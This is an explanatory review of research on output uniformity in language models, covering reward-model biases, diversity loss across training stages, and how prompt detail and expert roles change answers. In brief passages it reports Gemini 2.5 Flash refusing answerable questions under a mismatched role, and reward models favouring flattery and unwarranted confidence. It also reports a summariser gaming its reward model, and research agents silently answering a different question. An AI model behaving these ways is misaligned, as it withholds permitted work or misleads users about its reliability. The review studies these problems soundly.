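The same equation suggests fixing this by raising the reward of good but unlikely answers until they match the likely ones. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1s and 2s about equally often. In the chat test, one version of the method raised the average number of different answers to 4.62 and also scored better on a second reward model not used in training. So developers may not have to give up quality to get variety, although this was a very small model.

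GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis explains why a model might settle on one answer, but not why that answer would be typical. The highest-scoring metaphor about time could be a strange one. Typicality bias offers a reason for the river metaphor to score highest. It gives familiar answers a small advantage in reward, which a low $\beta$ then magnifies.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Training can reward length and formatting, as well as typicality, when they don't make an answer more useful. Between 2023 and 2024, several teams found that reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra words added little. Singhal and colleagues also found that length correlated with people's choices in the preference data. Other work from 2024 found a similar bias towards lists, emojis and other formatting. These findings came from models that are now old, but they led developers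 to start correcting for length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features by changing one at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They then reversed the change with a second rewrite, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Four reward models, three chat models and three people per pair chose between the versions.

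The models chose the list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. One vague answer, for instance, said that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" without explaining how.

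People, however, favoured lists nearly as much as the reward models did, with only about 15% disagreement. Some readers find bulleted answers generic, but others may sincerely prefer them, at least for the short factual questions in this test.

Part of the problem seems to start with a slight imbalance in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the dataset behind all four reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was just 54.4%, yet the reward models strongly favoured it. A model learning to predict raters' choices can easily use such a feature as a shortcut, even if it only slightly raises an answer's chance of being chosen.

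Adding training examples in which the jargon-heavy or vague answer loses to another answer reduced the disagreement with people by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. The disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far.

Newer reward models can also overcorrect for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models would choose correct answers over wrong ones on school mathematics problems, then repeated the test with the correct answers padded from an average of 171 words to 477. An older model did no better than chance on the normal versions but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several of the newest models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length.

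All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested still gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Training a chat model on such a reward would make it sound confident by default, whether or not it had grounds for confidence.

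It is unclear how much of the preference for longer answers is a mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a modest lean towards longer answers in human preference data, and length alone predicted people's choices poorly. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, and people preferred it 66.9% of the time. Changing the lengths didn't show whether people were responding to length or quality, because cutting an answer can remove useful analysis and lengthening one can add it. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that collects people's preferences between chatbots, and treats many of these effects as ordinary features of human judgement rather than rating errors.

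Developers also use chat models in place of human raters, which could make the problem worse if training makes those models favour predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested for this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using versions of small models from two families at successive stages of training. They asked each version to choose the better of two short stories. Training barely changed the preference for the more predictable story. Every estimated increase was below one percentage point, though the data couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the most different pairs.

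Training made these judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. It also made them nearly useless at judging which story was "more creative". One judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. A developer couldn't reward originality just by asking a model like this which story is more creative.

### When people disagree

Preference data usually records only a few opinions about each answer, which hides how much people differ. For the Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. The ratings included 18,750 scores from 1 to 5 for individual answers and 12,500 choices between two answers to the same open question. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs opinions were spread almost evenly across the options.

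Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four chat models acting as judges. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed.

Some of that drop is unavoidable. There is little real difference to detect among answers that people rate about equally, so the correlation would fall even for a good reward model. Average ratings are also less certain when raters disagree. The result means that reward models' scores are least informative where many answers are acceptable, but it doesn't prove that the models are especially weak on open questions.

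The same caution applies to Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons, which used the majority vote of three people. If the public is evenly split on a pair, that vote is close to random, and even an excellent reward model will disagree with it about half the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) makes a similar point about creative writing and recommends studying the whole spread of preferences instead of a single win rate.

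Even a reward model that measured the split perfectly could produce a one-sided default. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards determines the share of people who prefer each answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer one opening for a wedding speech and 40% prefer another. The difference in reward is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the two openings start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model uses them in the same 60/40 split. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it uses the first about 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the second almost never see it.

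## At which stage of training do answers become alike?

In 2026, several teams compared open models after each stage of training. They mostly found that answers lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference training, and that the remaining answers tend to be ones the base model was already likely to give. Preference training often narrows the range further, by an amount that differs a lot between models. The teams were testing an earlier explanation, which blamed preference training. Typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text, is one reason it might narrow a model's answers.

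### How RLHF got the blame

According to Parikh, the earliest account of the problem is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) by the pseudonymous researcher Janus. It compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When Janus rewrote text-davinci-002's replies partway through, the model usually returned to almost the same ending.

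The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Several people then told Janus that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data, but with a method it described only as "similar but slightly different". The observations still stood, but this prominent example of collapse had some other cause. Janus continued to think that RLHF could also cause collapse. In one of OpenAI's own experiments, a summarising model trained too hard against its reward model had written summaries that all followed a single template, with recurring typos.

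Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs better than SFT did, but made their outputs less varied. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguished variety in the next token from variety in whole outputs, and reported that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

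Comparing an RLHF model with an SFT model shows what RLHF adds, but measuring how much variety SFT had already removed also requires the base model.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made that comparison with 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave each version prompts from 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Their main measure of variety is the average distance in meaning between two answers, calculated as 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings.

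All the versions come from one base model. The Think models learn to reason before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
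| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The two main lines, Think and Instruct, used different SFT data. Think used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

Instruct's SFT also started from the Think model that had already been through SFT. The first round of SFT had cut variety to 38% of the base model's. The second, which used broader data, raised it to 62%, restoring about two-fifths of what had been lost, so SFT doesn't always reduce variety. The broader data probably helped, but retraining the model on almost anything new might have restored some variety.

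Most of Instruct's 23% loss of variety at DPO came from summaries, mathematics, factual questions and a test of predicting what code does. DPO had less effect on the four tasks made up of stories and other open-ended requests, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. On those tasks, SFT removed 47% to 65% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed 2% to 15%.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, partly because training changed the model so little. A judge model comparing its stories with the base model's chose RL-Zero's about half the time. The rewards were for tasks such as mathematics and code, so they did little to change its stories.

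Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Variety stayed low on most tasks, so they conclude that the loss is in the weights and that changing the answer format can't undo it. But for summaries of Reddit posts, the average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, which doesn't fit this conclusion. The summaries also became much worse, so this wasn't a useful way to get variety back.

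### Was the lost variety worth having?

A base model scores well on variety if it gives five different wrong answers to a problem. To separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of different correct ones, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones.

On HumanEval, a programming test, variety among all answers fell from 0.411 for the base model to 0.093 for the finished Instruct model. Among correct programs, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. Nearly all of the loss came from the model no longer producing broken programs.

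Other tasks lost more that was worth keeping. The share of the overall drop that remained among correct answers was:

- less than 10% on HumanEval
- 38% on MBPP, another programming test
- 57% to 64% on mathematics
- 83% on IFEval, which asks for texts that meet set requirements, such as a particular format.

IFEval is the most relevant of these to ordinary writing. Many different texts can meet the same requirements, and the trained models produced a much narrower range of them.

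The models became more reliable at solving problems that the base model could already solve some of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. But with 16 attempts at each problem, every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps less when its answers are alike. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model slightly less accurate.

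Stories can't be filtered for correctness. By one measure, 16 stories written for the same prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories from the base model, and about 2.6 from each of the finished Think and Instruct models. After training, the stories were more alike in content but more varied in wording. The judge still preferred each trained model's stories to the base model's 97.3% of the time.

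This result isn't evidence that readers like stock stories, because the judge was another language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Beating a base model is also easy, since base models aren't trained to follow a writing prompt. And the judge compared stories one pair at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for repeating a story.

Most of the gain in win rate came early. After SFT, Instruct's stories already won 93.1% of the time, and their variety had halved. DPO and reinforcement learning added about four points to the win rate and removed roughly a quarter of the remaining variety. Those stages may have improved the stories more than the win rate shows, because a rate that starts at 93% has little room to rise.

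Shypula and colleagues found in 2025 that models with preference training keep more variety among high-quality outputs, as Karouzos and colleagues report. A chat model may therefore give someone choosing between drafts more usable options than a base model would, even though its full set of drafts is less varied.

### Does SFT teach the favourites or reveal them?

SFT could narrow a model's answers by teaching it stock answers, or by bringing out answers it had already learned to favour. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested these two explanations by controlling what the training examples contained.

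The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples, none of which asked for a metaphor, and 30 metaphors that taught the format "[topic] is a [image]". The 30 metaphors avoided the five test topics and the images the researchers expected to see. After training, they asked the model for 100 metaphors on each test topic: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

The model still used some images much more often than others. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, although none of these images was in the 30 metaphors. On average, the most common image for a topic accounted for 39% of answers. Metaphors for hope were more varied.

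Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When they added the model's most common image, its average share rose from 39% to 69%. When they added the sixth most common image, it reached only 1% to 12%. Implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich, did not become common. By then the model had trained on each added example about 14 times, because training repeated the whole dataset.

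But the model did pick up the sandwich once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. This result suggests that SFT data can introduce favourites as well as amplify them, though implausible images need more repetition. Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT data can only amplify favourites is therefore too strong. Five copies made up only about 0.5% of this small dataset, and a developer's full training set could easily repeat a common phrase or idea far more often than that.

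They also tested base models without any further training. When they asked Llama's base model to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, it compared time to a river in 87% of completions. With the same opening, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of completions.

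Examples in the prompt also affected how varied the answers were. When the prompt included three well-known metaphors about other topics, 82% of Llama's answers used a river and 17% used a thief. When the three metaphors were less conventional, 27% used a river, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different images.

So the favourites were there before SFT, but they may not all come from human writing. "Sure! Happy to help." sounds like a chatbot, so it may lead a base model to imitate chatbot answers in its training text. Fortier and colleagues similarly suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models because its pretraining data may have contained more text resembling a chat model's answers.

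The most common answers can also change. When Llama's base model was prompted like an assistant, its most common metaphors were a time machine for nostalgia and a bridge for language. After the 30-metaphor training, they were a photograph and a map. A base model seems to contain several sets of common answers, and both prompts and SFT can affect which set appears.

### More evidence from single words and numbers

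Parikh's one-word census supports this explanation across a much wider range of topics. Parikh gave the same 96 requests to the published checkpoints of three models and measured how often they gave the most common answer among the 105 models in the main census.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
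| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT accounts for the largest step in each row. Part of that step is simply learning to answer the question.

To get around this, Parikh took about six of the most popular answers in each category and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. The base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT didn't raise this figure, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it increased the favourite's share of the probability among those candidates from 44% to 58%.

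"Serendipity" is an exception. When asked 200 times to pick a word, the 32B base model never gave it. It became the most common answer after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but in some of them a made-up random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. Those examples could have taught the model to answer "serendipity" when asked for any word, but nobody has tested this by removing them and retraining.

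Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied random choices, such as a dice roll or a number from 1 to 50. They tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on 15 such tasks, each with 100 different openings, from playful to formal. The numbers the base models chose most often changed with the opening. After SFT, the opening had little effect, and the pattern of choices closely matched one that the base model had produced with a particular opening.

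This may explain why the numbers text-davinci-002 gave most often in Janus's tests seemed unrelated to the base model's. Janus tried relatively few prompts, and another might have led the base model to favour the same numbers. However, Samanta and colleagues picked the closest match from 100 candidates after seeing the SFT results, which makes a good match easier to find. Their finding that the opening stopped mattering after SFT is their most convincing evidence, because it doesn't depend on choosing a match.

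### How much does preference training add?

In the same experiments, DPO and reinforcement learning mostly made the most likely numbers even more likely and rarely brought in new ones. One exception was the task of picking a number from 1 to 500.

For longer answers, the size of the effect depends on the model. Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the Hivemind study's 100 open questions and calculated the average similarity after each stage.

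| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues call the later increases in similarity modest, which is true of Olmo 3 but not of Tülu 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically have similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72 on these questions. If the two groups' scores are comparable, Tülu 3's answers after SFT were only about as similar as answers with different ideas, and DPO caused much of the increase in similarity.

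In the census, by contrast, DPO moved Tülu 3 slightly away from the most popular answers. Both results can be right, because DPO can make longer answers alike in ways that affect embedding similarity but can't show up in a single word.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) blames DPO more directly. Liu sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions from successive versions of Zephyr, an older chat model, and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers were of the same kind. The share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. This measure registers only complete agreement, so a drop from eight kinds of answer to two wouldn't count. Liu also measured the model's average uncertainty about the next token, which fell more at DPO than at SFT. In Tülu 3, the share with complete agreement was only 0.5% after all training stages, so Liu too concludes that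 the training recipe matters.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the effects of SFT and DPO on stories written by OLMo 2 varied with the training recipe and model size.

### Which explanation fits best?

Pretraining best explains which answers become stock answers. It explains why a model compared time to a river after training on 30 metaphors that didn't mention one, and why base models already rank the most popular word first in most categories. It doesn't explain why a base model gives varied answers to a plain prompt, or where "serendipity" came from.

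Answers become more alike during SFT because it teaches the model to answer as one consistent assistant, however the request is phrased. The model then loses the variety that came from imitating many different writers. The differences between the Think and Instruct models suggest that the data matters too. Preference training further reduces the remaining variety, and it has the most effect when SFT has left a lot of it, as in Tülu 3.

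Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw SFT examples from many different models, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse data would solve the problem. Fortier's team changed only a few dozen examples, so their experiments are weak evidence about the effect of replacing millions. But Think and Instruct ended up with similar variety, at 38% and 34% of the base model's, despite their different data. Broader SFT data may only delay the loss of variety if DPO then removes what SFT preserved.

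All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and many experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the intermediate versions of their flagship models, and Parikh says applying these results about training stages to leading commercial models is an argument by analogy.

The census's two DeepSeek models share a base model, so comparing them gives some evidence about larger systems. v3.2's answers were more varied than v3-0324's, but v3.2 went through both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the difference.

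## What does more detail in the prompt change?

A short request contains little information about who is asking, so even a chat model without mode collapse would tend to give a generic answer. More detail leaves less for the model to infer. In controlled tests, the details that help most are ones the model couldn't have inferred, such as the exact scope of a question. General instructions, such as telling the model that it is an expert, change the style of an answer more reliably than its accuracy.

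### The best guess about a stranger

Suppose many people ask a model how raising interest rates lowers inflation. On a made-up scale from 0 (simple) to 10 (technical), the explanations they want average 5, with a variance of 4. One of these people, an economics lecturer, wants a 9.

If the prompt gives no clue, the model's best guess is 5, which minimizes the average squared error across all users. That error is 4, the same as the variance.

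The model could instead pick a level at random, in proportion to how many users want it. Its answers would vary much more, but they would fit users worse on average. The average squared error would double to 8, and for the lecturer it would rise from 16 to 20.

Now suppose the lecturer's prompt points to a 9, but imprecisely, with a noise variance of $v$. If users' wishes and the noise both follow bell curves, the best guess is a weighted average of the clue and the typical user:

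$$\text{best guess} = \frac{4}{4+v}\times 9 \;+\; \frac{v}{4+v}\times 5$$

A vague clue, such as "I know some economics", might have a noise variance of 4, which gives a guess of 7. A clearer clue, such as "I teach monetary policy to undergraduates", might have a noise variance of 1, which gives a guess of 8.2. This guess still leans towards the average because some people who write that sentence want a simpler explanation.

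Real requests leave many such details open at once. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to test models. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some requests in more than one group. They also had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers would suit different people. By its ratings, the answers suited users with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts, much as the 5 in the example would.

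### Is it worth explaining yourself?

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, use the same weighted average in a model of how much users choose to explain. Each user weighs the effort of explaining against the cost of an answer that doesn't fit. With the numbers above, the user picks $v$ to minimise

$$\text{average squared error} + \lambda \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{4}{v}\right)$$

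The second term measures how much information the user gives, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the effort of giving it. Removing the noise entirely would take infinite effort, so some noise always remains.

The model might interpret a vague prompt as anything from a 6 to a 12, so the errors below are averages over the possible interpretations. They don't account for effort.

| What the user explains | Error if the user wants 9 | Error if the user wants 6 |
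|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1 |
| A rough idea ($v=4$) | 5 | 1.25 |
| A clear idea ($v=1$) | 1.28 | 0.68 |

Even a rough explanation helps the lecturer a great deal. The user who wants a 6 does better by giving no explanation than a rough one, because the model could misinterpret it and give an answer further from 6 than the default. A clear explanation would help this user a little, but it may not be worth the effort.

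Castro and colleagues show that this pattern holds in general. Users with common preferences accept the default, and those with rarer preferences explain more of what they want. Users with the rarest preferences do the task themselves, because explaining it would take more effort than the work. The output fits worst for users in between, whose preferences are just close enough to the average that they accept the default.

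The AI in this model makes no mistakes and has no mode collapse, but if everyone uses it, the results are still less varied than people's preferences. So some of the sameness in AI-assisted writing could come from users sensibly deciding that an answer is good enough.

This theory assumes that users know what they want and can predict the default. Real users often notice what they left out only after reading an answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research tool. In 176 of 203 cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, the final version added information missing from the first. The first version had left out the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of those 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

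### One request, before and after

Castro and colleagues tried their idea on their own paper. They uploaded it to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, and asked for an abstract in two separate chats.

| | Bare request | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt specified | An abstract | A concise abstract for an operations research journal, in simple language, with an optimistic tone, four named topics and a 150-word limit |
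| What came back | A competent abstract, but too long and wordy for their taste, with no mention of the type of model they used | An abstract of about 145 words that introduces their Bayesian model and covers all four topics |

Both chats included the paper, so the second prompt mostly added the authors' judgement about what mattered in it. The new abstract fitted better, but it closed with the claim that "thoughtful AI design can combine efficiency with inclusivity", which could end almost any paper about AI. The request for optimism may have encouraged that. With only one answer to each prompt, chance could also explain some of the difference.

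### Which details help?

A prompt can contain several kinds of detail. The lecturer's might include all of these:

| Detail | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the answer is for | "Students will revise from this" |
| Audience | What readers already know | "Second-year economics students" |
| Source material | Facts the model may not have | The central bank's latest report |
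| Examples | Qualities that are hard to describe | Two earlier handouts |
| Format | The layout | "A one-page handout" |
| Constraints | Limits on what is acceptable | "Under 400 words, and define every symbol" |
| Role | A point of view and a manner | "You are an economist" |

Details about purpose and audience can change which answer is best. When Malaviya and colleagues showed people answers to requests without these details, 49% preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's answer and 40% preferred GPT-4o's. They then gave both the models and the judges details about the user and the request, and 53% preferred GPT-4o's answer while 33% preferred Gemini's.

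That result compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either improved. The extra context also combined about nine details, only one of which was purpose. A separate test showed that stating a need doesn't guarantee a suitable answer. GPT-4o adapted well to some users and poorly to others, with especially large gaps for length and level of detail. All of these models are now old.

Wen and colleagues ran a cleaner test with newer systems. They took research questions from three benchmarks and removed one kind of detail at a time. Then GPT-5.4 and two smaller models trained for research searched the web and wrote reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report against the requirements in the complete question.

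Removing the scope or replacing a technical term with a general one, such as "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", lowered the scores substantially in most comparisons. Removing preferences, such as criteria for a comparison, had a smaller effect. But only 150 questions had a preference to remove, compared with 477 that had a scope, so the test was less likely to detect an effect. The scores also mainly measured coverage, so they might understate how much the wrong format would bother a user.

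The citations supported the reports' claims about equally well whether or not the question was complete. A vague question therefore tended to produce a well-sourced answer to a different question, which is hard for a user to spot. The research systems usually didn't point out that anything was missing, and when they did, they mostly stated an assumption and continued.

Background text helps most when the model knows little about the subject. *Beyond Recall* (2026) tested this with questions about particular people, answered with and without information about them. For the nine people the model had done worst on without help, a structured profile of about 7,000 tokens improved the answers to seven in ten questions. The original texts about those people were roughly 25 times longer and helped about as often. A user with a long document may therefore do just as well giving the model a good summary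 of it, at least for questions like these.

**Examples.** Sargent's two sample texts changed the style of GPT-6's dinner messages, but that test involved only three chats. In a larger experiment with metaphors, Fortier and colleagues found that an example can also carry over qualities the user didn't mean to request, such as being conventional.

**Format and constraints.** Models meet many requirements that users don't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as planning a trip, by leaving some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about bad weather.

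So prompts often don't need to include an instruction like "start with a summary", but they should include unusual conditions. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered compliance by 22.6%. But as the number of requirements in a prompt rose from one to 19, compliance with them also fell, by as much as 19%, and the problem was worst in smaller models. Yang and colleagues also built a tool that chose which requirements to include, which improved performance and shortened the prompts by 43%.

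A model may also stop meeting a requirement that the prompt doesn't state. When OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another in 2024, the new version was 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim unless the prompt asked for them. It is therefore safer to state a requirement, even if the model currently meets it by default.

### Does the exact wording matter?

Researchers at the Wharton School have tested several popular prompting tips on difficult multiple-choice questions, where they could check every answer. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), they asked GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 science questions, repeating each question 100 times per prompt.

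Starting a prompt with "Please answer the following question" instead of "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 attempts per wording, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. But the polite wording helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the effects cancelled out across the full set.

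The scoring rule also mattered. GPT-4o did fairly well when it had to answer a question correctly in at least 51 of 100 attempts, but under most prompts it barely beat random guessing when it had to be right all 100 times. The same prompt could reasonably seem good enough to a user who asks once but too unreliable to a company that needs the same correct answer every day.

Meincke and colleagues found that models answered fewer science questions correctly when the prompt no longer said how to format the answer. Yang and colleagues found that models handle format well without help, but they measured whether models followed sensible conventions rather than whether the answers were correct.

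Other prompting techniques had little effect on average. According to Wharton's *Research and Insights*, offering the model a tip or threatening it made no significant difference overall. Like politeness, these techniques changed some individual answers dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which ones. Telling a model to think step by step modestly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning, but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained little from the instruction because they already work through problems before answering, and they took 20% to 80% longer. The result for reasoning models is more useful now, since GPT-6 Astra always reasons.

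### What does a role change?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice to give the model a role, such as "You are an expert AI tax analyst". In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether such roles make answers more accurate. They compared expert roles with no role on six models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each question 25 times.

On the 198 science questions, no expert role reliably improved accuracy for any model, even when the expertise matched the subject. In a second test covering engineering, law and chemistry, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only modestly. When the role didn't match the subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 11 of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

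Roles that implied ignorance, such as a toddler, often lowered accuracy. So a role can stop a model from using knowledge it has, but it doesn't seem to add any.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) similarly found that expert roles lowered scores on a knowledge test, and that longer role descriptions lowered them more. But the roles raised scores in five of eight categories of chat task, including writing. For an email to a supervisor, a version written with no role scored 7 out of 10, while one written in the role of a writing expert began with a specific subject line and scored 9. In science, the role seems to have helped by making answers more structured, which the judging model rated higher.

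The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found real chats in which users had given the model a role, then made a matching version of each request without the role. Both versions contained the same constraints, which a program could check, and a model judged the other qualities. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed when the prompt included the role.

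| Model | Following constraints | Expert depth | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 | +9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +0.5 |

Adding a role to the prompt made all eight models in the study worse at following constraints, by 17 to 30 points. One request was for a hospital guideline with no commas. The answer written without a role had none, while the one written as a cardiologist was more expert but used commas. A role may interfere less with ordinary instructions than with artificial ones like this, though the constraints also included common requirements such as word counts.

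The other effects depended on the model. Roles added a lot of expert depth to Qwen's answers and none to Claude's. Ji and colleagues' scores give little support to their conclusion that roles lead models to include more unsupported specifics, such as made-up references. The changes in score ranged from 2.5 points worse to 0.9 points better, and two of the eight models improved.

The gains in correctness are compatible with Basil and colleagues' results. A judging model measured those gains by scoring long answers against a checklist, so a fuller answer could earn more credit. Basil and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, which are a better test of whether a role makes a model more accurate.

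More depth can also make an answer harder to read. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles. Another model scored the answers out of 5. With the best method of choosing a role, expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The overall average barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38.

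Giving the model a role helped slightly when users wanted advice, for instance about chest pain, and hurt slightly when they wanted an explanation, as in "How does raising interest rates actually bring down inflation?" A curious beginner asking that question would probably do better without telling the model to act as an economist, but a lecturer might welcome the role.

These tests compare prompts with and without a role. A direct request for technical depth, which the tests don't include, might produce the same gain without making the model worse at following other instructions. Basil and colleagues recommend working on instructions for the specific task before adding a role.

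### Can people learn to write better prompts?

People seem to improve at prompting with a little instruction, but the evidence is weaker than the number of courses and guides might suggest.

In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues recruited 107 adults who had rarely or never used ChatGPT. Each participant tried three times to get it to act as a teacher and explain the dangers of social media. Each participant then studied one of three sets of guidelines and tried three more times. The researchers wrote one set for this kind of task and took another from published work, and ChatGPT wrote the third.

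Prompts and conversations both improved significantly after the training, and the choice of guidelines made no measurable difference. The guidelines may still differ in quality, because the groups had only 20, 57 and 30 people and some of the advice overlapped. There was no untrained group, so participants may have improved through practice alone. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, and its labels matched the researchers' about 73% of the time.

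*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, published by Tran, Marwan and Price in June 2026, reports a randomised trial with first-year engineering students. One group had a 45-minute lesson on prompting, and the comparison group spent the same time learning to read code. The analysis covered 55 students.

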